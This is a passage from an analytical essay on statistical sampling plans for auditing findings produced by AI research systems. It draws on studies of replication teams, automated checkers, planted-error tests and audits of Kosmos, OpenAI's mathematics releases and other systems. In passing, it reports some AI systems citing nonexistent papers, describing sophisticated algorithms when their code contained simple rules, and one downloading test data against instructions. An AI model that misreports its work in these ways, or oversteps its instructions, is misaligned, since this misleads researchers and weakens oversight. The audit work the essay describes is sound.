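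Even if the original code worked for all 38 findings in a sample, the human-only teams would wrongly fail about two of them, and the laboratory's plan would reject about 8% of such batches. The AI-led teams would wrongly fail about 24. A failed rerun by an AI agent with this record is therefore very weak evidence against the finding.

The teams were much worse at finding errors than at rerunning code. Some of the papers contained coding errors that the organizers knew about but had not disclosed. Teams missed 85% of these errors on average, and AI-led teams missed about 15 percentage points more than human-only teams. Suppose a check catches only 15% of wrong findings and never fails a true one. A batch with 20% wrong findings would then have a 3% failure rate, and the 38-check plan would accept it more than 99% of the time. The laboratory would see few or no failures in the sample and have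 no reason to suspect the check.

The experiment ran between February and November 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. Brodeur and colleagues call the 37% a lower bound on what an autonomous system could do. The teams had only a day, and nobody paid them for good results. The figures for people may stay accurate longer than those for AI, and they suggest that even a careful reader who has the code will miss most mistakes in it.

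### Newer automated checkers

In *FactReview*, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent system. It extracts a paper's claims, compares them with the literature, works through derivations, inspects any published code and sometimes runs it. It then labels each claim as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified. The main version uses GPT-5.5. Yue and colleagues compared its labels with those of human annotators on 300 papers, 52 of them AI-generated.

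FactReview gave the label "supported" to 207 (6.8%) of the 3,050 claims that the annotators considered flawed or questionable, and to 3,130 (77.6%) of the 4,033 that they considered supported. If a laboratory counted any other label as a failure, d would be 93% and a would be 22%, very close to the values for the imaginary replication at the start of this section. With these values, the 38-check plan would accept a batch with 5% wrong claims only about 2% of the time.

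Many of the failures would be claims that the system had not reached a verdict on. FactReview labelled 76.4% of the problem claims as flawed or questioned and left about 17% unverified. People were no more decisive. Ten graduate students with reviewing experience judged claims from 36 of the papers and labelled 54% of those claims unverified. A sampling plan needs a rule for unverified claims before the checks begin. If they count as failures, the plan will reject some good batches, and if they count as passes, it will accept some bad ones. Leaving them out makes the sample smaller, and also less representative if false findings are harder to check.

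FactReview also shows that a checker's error rates from one set of papers can mislead when applied to another. On AI-generated papers it supported 8.4% of the problem claims and 72.0% of the good ones, making both kinds of mistake more often than it did across all 300 papers. If 5% of the claims in an AI-generated batch were wrong, about 31% of the batch would fail the check. A laboratory that corrected this figure with the checker's error rates for all 300 papers would estimate that 12% of the claims were wrong, more than twice the true share.

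These numbers measure agreement with annotators, who can also be wrong. Two annotators independently labelled the same 500 claims and agreed on 82.6% of them, and a third person settled the disagreements. A claim only had to be supported by the available evidence, which is an easier standard to meet than being true. FactReview also seldom did anything like a replication, because only 28 of the papers had code and running it produced usable evidence in only 8 cases. The model cost an average of $3.20 per paper, so such a system could cheaply screen all 400 of the laboratory's findings and help decide which to replicate, but a pass from it can't replace new data.

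A stricter checker would not necessarily be better. Yue and colleagues could adjust how much evidence the system needed to support a claim. On the most lenient setting, it supported 84.7% of the good claims, up from 77.6%, but also 10.4% of the problem claims, up from 6.8%. When few findings in a batch are wrong, most inspection errors come from good claims that fail, so the lenient setting would give the laboratory a more useful failure rate.

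### Planted errors

Another way to test a checker is to insert errors on purpose. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built an AI research system that stores a structured record of every analysis, along with separate audit agents that search the record. They took 50 claims from the system's work on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different sets of 25 and asked an auditor based on GPT-5.6 to find the altered claims.

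The auditor's F1 score combines the share of altered claims that it flagged with the share of flagged claims that were in fact altered, and a perfect score is 1. The auditor scored 0.965 with the full research record and 0.268 with only the written report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the report alone was almost worthless for finding the altered ones.

The organization of the record also mattered. Auditors did less well with the output of Kosmos. In one claim, the share of stars with data in a certain colour band had been changed from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors noticed. The true figure was in the record, but the obvious summary didn't include it and only pointed to the file that did.

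Queen and colleagues also gave human reviewers an hour to find planted errors in a paper. The four reviewers who had only the paper and its code found an average of 0.25 errors each, and the four who could also question an audit agent found an average of 3.5. Eight people are too few for a precise comparison, but the low average without the agent agrees with what Brodeur and colleagues found.

Half of the claims in this test were false, so an F1 of 0.965 overstates how well the auditor would do in an ordinary batch, where fewer findings are wrong. The auditor would get that score if it flagged 96.5% of the altered claims and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the others. In a batch with 5% wrong findings, the same auditor would flag about 8% of the findings, and four in ten of those flags would be mistaken.

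Each planted error also contradicted the system's own record, so a patient search could expose it. If the system had used bad data from the start and reported the results faithfully, the record and the report would agree. Queen and colleagues say that their scores measure how well auditors find errors in research records, not absolute scientific correctness. Auditors can sometimes do more. In a separate project, one traced some suspicious predictions to test data that the system had downloaded against instructions.

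### Calibrating the laboratory's own checks

The laboratory could estimate a and d itself by planting findings in the sample, some known to be true and some known to be false. The replication teams would test every finding the same way, without knowing which were which. The share of planted true findings that fail replication estimates a, and the share of planted false findings that fail estimates d.

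This adds a second source of sampling error. With n ordinary checks, m₁ planted true findings and m₂ planted false ones, and with f for the observed failure rate, the variance of the corrected error rate is approximately

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × a(1 − a)/m₁ + p² × d(1 − d)/m₂] / (d − a)²

When p is small, p² is tiny and (1 − p)² is close to 1, so the planted true findings matter far more than the planted false ones. If 95% of a batch is true, for example, the laboratory mainly needs to know how often true findings fail replication.

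Suppose the true error rate is 5%, replications have 80% power and the laboratory checks 136 findings. If it knows a and d exactly, the standard error of its estimate is 4.9 percentage points. If it has to estimate a from 40 planted true findings, the standard error rises to 9.4 points. Using 136 planted findings would reduce it to 6.5 points but require twice as many replications as checking the batch alone. Calibration therefore takes too many replications for one batch. It makes more sense for a laboratory that will use the same replication method on many similar batches and can reuse the estimate of a.

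The planted findings must also resemble the real ones. Textbook results with large effects would pass too easily and make *a* look too small, and an AI checker might recognize them from its training data. Crude false findings, such as a reversed sign in a well-known result, would make *d* look too large. Better candidates are recent findings that several teams have already tested with large samples, including some that held up and some that didn't. New fields, where a laboratory would most want to use an AI research system, may have few of these.

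Human checkers can serve as a cheaper benchmark. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a language model pipeline built to reanalyse SCORE studies and a plan to compare it with existing human reanalyses of 84 of them. A laboratory can use such a comparison to judge whether the program could replace a person, but not to estimate a or d, because a program that agreed perfectly with human analysts would also make all their mistakes.

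### When the producer and the checker make the same mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the system's. This assumption is doubtful if both are language models with similar training, and more so if they are the same model. If the system misreads a column in a public dataset and reports a false finding, a checker that misreads the same column will confirm it.

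Suppose 20% of the findings in a batch are wrong, and the checker would make half of those errors too. Even if the checker is otherwise perfect, only 10% of findings fail. The 38-check plan then accepts the batch 67% of the time, compared with 10% if the checker caught every error. Checking more findings wouldn't help, since replicating all 400 would still give a failure rate of 10%. A second checker based on a similar model might pass the same false findings.

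Planted errors may not expose the problem either. If people write them, or a program makes them by changing numbers in a report, they will not include the mistakes that seem reasonable to both models, so the checker could find every planted error and still miss half of the real ones. The laboratory could instead plant mistakes that experts have found in the system's earlier output, but these would leave out any that the experts missed.

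Nobody appears to have measured how often an AI research system and an AI checker make the same mistake about a finding. FactReview's higher rate of false support on AI-generated papers may reflect only how hard those papers are to check, rather than shared mistakes, since its rate was even higher, 9.5%, on papers from the journal *Nature Communications*.

A laboratory can reduce the risk by having people or a different kind of method check part of the sample. A new measurement is the best protection, because a misread column can't affect data from a different instrument. If the laboratory can run only a few such checks, it should use some of them on randomly chosen findings that the AI checker has passed. If 3 of 20 such findings fail independent experiments with high statistical power, the AI checker is probably missing errors. People raise false alarms too, as when a critic withdrew an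 objection to an OpenAI proof.

### What error rate to accept

The laboratory's acceptable error rate of 5% looks strict compared with the record of human research. If about half the findings in a batch of published social science fail to replicate, the 38-check plan would accept that batch less than once in a million tries. An AI system whose findings replicate much more often than the published literature could still fail the plan almost every time.

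One response is to judge the system against people rather than a fixed limit. The laboratory could replicate AI and human findings from the same field, using the same methods. Inspection error would then affect both groups, so the laboratory could compare their failure rates without knowing a or d, as long as the two sets are equally hard to replicate. Telling a 30% failure rate from a known human rate of 50% takes about 50 checks, with the usual risks. If the laboratory must also measure the human rate, it needs about 100 findings from each source.

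The SCORE figures are a poor substitute for this comparison. They cover only positive results in social and behavioural science, from papers that a team was able and willing to replicate. The researchers selected 1,500 eligible papers and completed replications for 164. Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but with so few papers per field, these differences could be due to chance. An earlier project repeated 100 psychology studies and had a lower success rate. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) gives the share of significant results as 97% for the originals and 36% for the replications. Neither project measured how often findings in genetics or ecology are wrong.

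There are also good reasons to hold an AI system to a higher standard than the average paper. A system that delivers 400 findings a month with a 10% error rate adds 480 false claims to the literature each year, while a research group that publishes ten claims a year, half of them wrong, adds five. Readers may also find human papers easier to judge. The New York Times reports that experts in the SCORE project correctly predicted the outcome of about three quarters of 132 replications, while AI predictions were not yet reliable. Experts might do worse with AI-generated findings, which may all have equally fluent prose and tidy statistics.

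Tyner and colleagues point out that nobody knows the best rate of replication. Researchers who explore unlikely ideas should expect many false leads, while people who base a policy on a finding need much more certainty. This agrees with Deming's rule, in which the break-even error rate depends only on costs. In the earlier example, that rate is 10% whether human researchers are wrong 5% or 50% of the time.

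The error rate of human research matters when the laboratory has to choose between sources. If it must act on findings from one of them, a system with a 15% error rate is better than a literature with a 40% error rate, even though both are above the break-even rate. If it can wait and replicate the findings it uses, it should set the limit according to the consequences of being wrong. In either case, the limit should apply to the true error rate, not the share of replications that fail.

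## Audits of what AI research systems have produced

A limit on the true error rate is useful only if somebody can estimate that rate for real AI output. Several groups have audited such output since late 2025, although none was deciding whether to accept or reject a batch. We can still treat each audit as a sampling exercise and ask what the batch was, how the auditors chose what to check and what they counted as a defect.

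### A sample from three reports

Kosmos, an AI research system from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research objective from a scientist, works for up to 12 hours and writes three or four reports. In their paper *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) measured the system's accuracy using 102 statements from three reports that they call representative. Expert scientists marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature, and as refuted if they got a different result. The scientists couldn't see the code or papers behind each statement, so they couldn't just repeat the system's steps.

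The paper gives only percentages for each type of statement, so the counts in the next table are inferred. They are the whole numbers that fit those percentages and add up to 102. The intervals are calculated as if the statements were independent random draws.

| Type of statement | Supported | Inferred count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 64% to 92% |
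| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 36% to 77% |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 | 71% to 86% |

If about 21% of a system's findings were wrong, the laboratory's 38-check plan would accept only about 8% of its batches. A researcher who builds on an interpretation, often the most interesting part of a report, faces twice that 21% error rate. The difference between data analyses and interpretations is probably not due to chance. The two types had 16 failures in total, and if they were equally reliable, eight or more of the 16 would be among the 19 interpretations less than 2% of the time.

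Some of the refuted statements may be true, because competent analysts can get different results from the same data. If the experts wrongly refuted one true data analysis statement in ten and refuted every false one, about 5% of the data analysis statements would be false, instead of 14.5%. The check on literature statements could instead accept false statements, since a statement counts as supported if a published paper makes the same mistake.

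The percentages also depend on how the evaluators treated statements they were unsure about. Suppose they were undecided about ten of the 81 statements counted as supported. The supported share would fall to 70% if those ten counted as failures, but only to 77% if the evaluators excluded them.

The choice of reports is harder to correct for. Calling a report representative means somebody considered it typical, perhaps in length, field or quality. Without a random draw, nobody can calculate how far 79.4% might be from the rate for all Kosmos reports.

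Three reports is also a very small sample. Each contains about 34 statements, which share a dataset and a chain of reasoning. Even with a correlation of 0.1 within reports, the design effect would be 4.3, so the 102 statements would give about as much information as 24 independent ones, and the overall interval would widen to roughly 60% to 91%. Checking three statements from each of 34 reports would be worth about 85 independent ones, but it would cost more because the evaluators would need experts in many more fields.

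Mitchener and colleagues also describe seven discoveries by Kosmos, which they chose as highlights. These show what the system can achieve but can't be added to the sample. In one, Kosmos analysed data from the brains of cooled mice and closely matched the results of an unpublished study by human researchers. It concluded that the cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and tried to rule out that they were making new ones. The calculation was sound, but Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data couldn't settle this part of the interpretation, because they included only the levels of the chemicals and not how fast the cells produced them.

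### Three claims or four

An independent test of Kosmos shows how much the results of a small audit depend on the unit counted. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) gave the system three problems in radiation biology and compared its claims with results from randomly chosen genes in the same data.

- Kosmos claimed that the activity of five DNA damage response genes before irradiation predicts how strongly a cell line responds through the protein p53. About 76% of random sets of five genes had at least as strong a correlation with the response. Nusrat and Nusrat classified this claim as false.
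- It claimed that two genes, CDO1 and OGT, predict how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. CDO1 did better than 99.6% of random genes, but 34% of random genes did at least as well as OGT.
- It proposed a set of 12 genes for predicting the return of prostate cancer after treatment. This set ranked 248 patients by risk better than about 98% of random sets did, but 37% of random sets had an equally large effect on the estimated risk. Nusrat and Nusrat called the result plausible but uncertain.

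They summarize the outcome as one supported claim, one uncertain and one false. The supported claim is the one about CDO1, so their summary leaves out OGT. If each gene counts as a separate claim, only one of four claims clearly passed.

The claim judged false might be true. The test used only four cell lines, which can be ranked in 24 ways, so a perfect correlation in either direction would occur by chance one time in 12. An ordinary rank test therefore could not have reached the usual 5% significance level. Kosmos had no good evidence for its claim, which is a defect if findings must have adequate support. But if only false findings count as defects, the verdict should be "unsure".

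Nusrat and Nusrat reused the datasets that Kosmos had analysed, so their test could not reveal faults in the data. The test also provides little evidence of how often Kosmos is wrong, because one failure among three claims, even randomly chosen ones, would be consistent with any error rate from about 1% to 91%.

### Why withdrawals are not an error rate

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other manuscripts relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts,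 with changes ranging from repairing proofs to updating a citation. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported three withdrawals.

Of the 722 manuscripts, three (0.4%) were withdrawn and another 14 were revised, bringing the total to 2.4%. Neither figure is an error rate, because both count only mistakes that somebody has found, and perhaps nobody has checked some of the manuscripts. Counting the sign error once instead of three times would lower the figure further without changing the quality of the mathematics.

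How the error was found also matters. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. The lack of further withdrawals would be encouraging if OpenAI had carefully audited every manuscript, but much less so if a few experts happened to read the ones with errors.

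Experts tend to read what interests them. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field and found only seven relevant and one formally verified. His selection is useful to other number theorists, but it isn't a random sample of the release. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. This is an informed prior that a sample could test.

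OpenAI also chose which results to publish. It gave the model about 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The number of attempts matters because each is another chance to produce a convincing mistake, although an unsolved problem is not a defect if the model makes no claim about it. If the model wrote a persuasive but wrong proof for one problem in 50, it would produce 80 such proofs from 4,000 problems. If OpenAI published them all, each as the main result of a separate family, more than a fifth of the 372 families would be wrong.

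Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which would help researchers estimate how often it succeeds. However, several mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of the problems itself. If so, its success rate on those problems may not predict how well it answers questions that people ask.

### How to sample the manuscripts

Nobody appears to have published an audit of a random sample of these manuscripts. Designing one requires a suitable check. Mathematicians check proofs by following the reasoning, without collecting new data, so a correct proof can't fail because of a small sample, as a true finding in biology can. The reviewer can still misread a step, miss an error or be unable to follow the argument. An independent proof of the same theorem is the closest thing to a replication, and it can show that the theorem is true even if the first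 proof has a gap.

Auditors would have to decide whether a defect means a false theorem or an invalid proof. A proof that needs a repair may not matter to someone who only wants to use the theorem, but it will matter to anyone who wants to reuse the method of proof. An outdated citation would be a minor defect under either standard.

The auditors should then save a copy of the whole collection, because OpenAI keeps adding corrections and new formal proofs. They should sample this copy by family rather than by manuscript. A family contains almost two manuscripts on average, and a random draw of manuscripts would select large families more often than small ones. They should also record which results depend on which others, since a mistake like the sign error could spread from one family to another.

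Next, they should separate results by how much each has already been checked. According to Infobae, about 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If the same share applies to families, about 156 of the 372 have a formal proof and 216 don't. A single sample from all 372 could pass because the formalized results are sound, even if many of the others are not.

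Suppose the auditors want to accept the group of 216 families without formal proofs if its error rate is 2% and reject it if the rate is 10%, with the usual risks. The exact formula gives a plan that samples 48 families and accepts the group if at most two fail. This plan would accept the group about 96% of the time if four families were wrong, and about 9% of the time if 22 were.

For a formalized family, Lean can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but a person has to confirm that it proves the theorem stated in the manuscript. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean proof and the written proof in OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models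 may have produced two different proofs. Even so, readers could not rely on the Lean check as evidence that the written proof was correct.

Comparing statements should usually take less time than reading a full proof. If the auditors compared them for 30 of the 156 formalized families and found no mismatch, up to 13 families, or about 8%, could still have one.

Reviewers may be unable to understand some manuscripts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Auditors shouldn't replace such papers with more readable ones, because the readable ones may be more reliable. They should keep every family they drew and report how many they couldn't judge. Lee also asked an OpenAI chatbot about one result,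 and it called it a serious hallucination. That answer is useful as a verdict only if somebody knows how often the chatbot rejects correct proofs.

A rejected batch would be easier to deal with here than in biology, because OpenAI could try to formalize all 216 remaining families. That would be a form of rectifying inspection, though people would still have to compare the formal statements with the written ones.

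### Ten proofs reviewed one by one

If a batch is small enough, reviewers can check every finding instead of sampling. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results, each with a formal proof in Lean. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments that together covered all ten results. They found no confirmed substantive error in a main result that had survived further scrutiny.

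The reviews covered all ten results, but not necessarily every line. Three results had only one assessment, and many reviewers checked particular constants, lemmas or links between steps. For the eighth result, an inequality about the volume of convex shapes, one reviewer recommended minor revision and another major revision. The second reviewer found no mistake but thought some steps were too compressed to verify. Sienicki and Sienicki call this "verification incomplete". Under a sampling plan that allowed only pass or fail, this result would have to be classed as one or the other.

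The review also produced a false alarm. An early audit of the sixth result, in quantum information, found what looked like a reversed condition. The manuscript used a bar over a symbol to mean that an event does not happen, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, turning a probability of failure into a probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and the auditors withdrew it after looking at the typeset page. Under a plan that allowed no failures, this error could have caused all ten results to be rejected. A laboratory should therefore check each failure against the original document before counting it.

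Later research tested some of the conclusions independently. Another mathematician proved a stronger version of the seventh result, which concerned the difficulty of certain computations. OpenAI's result follows if that proof is valid and the definitions match. The fourth result concerned Connes's rigidity conjecture, a claim about when two groups must be the same. OpenAI announced an infinite family of counterexamples. A separate paper gave one pair, which is enough to disprove the conjecture but does not confirm the infinite family. That work was independent of OpenAI's project, though its author disclosed help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

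A correct result can also be defective because it fails to credit earlier work, and checking its proof in Lean doesn't reveal this. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

Reviewers looked at all ten results, so the verdict on this batch has no sampling error. But the batch is a poor guide to the system's other work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the results as "a selection", and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success. Even if the ten results were a random sample, finding no errors in them would be consistent with an error rate of up to 26%.

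The earlier First Proof challenge had a clearer denominator, because outside experts set ten problems and OpenAI published an attempt at every one. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five attempts were likely correct after expert feedback, one that OpenAI had been confident about was wrong, and several others remained under review. OpenAI could not leave out the problems its model failed to solve, although these ten cannot represent all of mathematics.

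### Claims that the records cannot settle

The results of the largest published comparison of several systems depend heavily on how unverifiable claims are treated. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, built XCIENTIST, a research system that keeps detailed records of its sources, designs and experiments. They compared it with three other systems on memory for AI agents, traffic forecasting and neural networks for physics.

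The audit checked whether each claim matched its evidence. A claim about earlier research had to agree with the cited source, a described method had to be the one the system had run, and a conclusion had to follow from the completed experiments. In the traffic project, for example, XCIENTIST was supposed to add a correction to an existing forecasting model, but its first attempt replaced the model. Crediting that attempt's score to the planned correction would have been a mismatch, even if the score was accurate.

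Each record in the audit covers one claim and one of these relations, so a claim can appear more than once. The auditors labelled each record as supported, mismatched or unverifiable within a fixed budget. They then used GPT-6 Astra with web access to reassess the 198 unverifiable records. The totals below are sums of their published counts.

| System | Records | Mismatched at first | Unverifiable at first | Mismatched after reassessment | Unverifiable after reassessment |
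|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) | 4 (1.1%) | 3 (0.8%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) | 9 (8.1%) | 9 (8.1%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) | 16 (14.4%) | 9 (8.1%) |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) | 23 (18.9%) | 7 (5.7%) |

EvoScientist's failure rate in the first audit was 1% if unverifiable records counted as passes and 51% if they counted as failures. After a second check, its mismatch rate was 8%. Most of the unverifiable records turned out to have support, but across the three comparison systems about one in five had a mismatch. That share is far higher than the first audit's confirmed mismatches would suggest, but far lower than if missing evidence were proof of an error.

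The share of claims that can't be verified at first is useful for a laboratory to know, even though it isn't an error rate. If half of a system's claims are hard to trace, checking them will take longer, and a fixed budget will cover fewer of them. The laboratory could require operators to supply complete records with each batch, and return any batch that lacks them without drawing a sample.

The second look covered only the unverifiable records, so it couldn't reveal mistakes among those the first audit had marked as supported. People then reviewed 20 selected records and kept 14 of the automated labels. Five records changed from unverifiable to supported after reviewers recovered missing files or results, and one changed from mismatched to supported after they reconsidered the scope of a citation. The 70% agreement isn't an estimate of the automated auditor's accuracy, because the reviewers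 had more evidence than it did and Wang and colleagues don't present the 20 records as a random sample.

The comparison between systems is similarly limited because each system made its own claims, so one that wrote modest conclusions could do better than one that attempted something harder. Wang and colleagues also designed XCIENTIST and the audit, and the system keeps the kind of records the audit checks for. They say their figures describe the records from three computational studies and do not estimate how often mismatches occur across independent runs.

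### Automated checks on references and code

Google researchers ran a narrower audit on 75 AI-written papers about five problems in the optimization of computer systems. Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, describe four checks:

1. Rerun the submitted code and compare the score with the one in the paper.
2. Inspect the code for attempts to exploit the scoring method or read the answers.
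3. Look up every reference in academic databases.
4. Compare the description of the method with the code.

In the worst of the comparison systems, 21% of references were to papers that didn't exist. The comparison systems often described sophisticated algorithms when the code contained a simple rule. All the papers cited by Google's own system existed, and all its reported scores matched the reruns.

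Google's system takes every reference from an academic database, so its references will almost always pass a check that looks for them in such databases. This makes its perfect score for references less impressive than it sounds. Taking references from a database is a good way to prevent invented ones, but a real paper may still not support the claim that cites it.

Other checks rely on the judgement of language models. *ScientistOne* (2026), the technical paper on the audit, explains that models inspect the code for rule violations several times and the majority verdict is used. If three inspections were each wrong 20% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong about 10% of the time. If they always made the same mistakes, the error rate would stay at 20%. The error rate from repeating a check with the same model is probably somewhere in between.

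A laboratory could easily check whether every reference in a batch of 400 findings exists, so it would have no reason to check only a sample. It could then draw a random sample of the references that exist and ask experts whether the cited papers support the claims.
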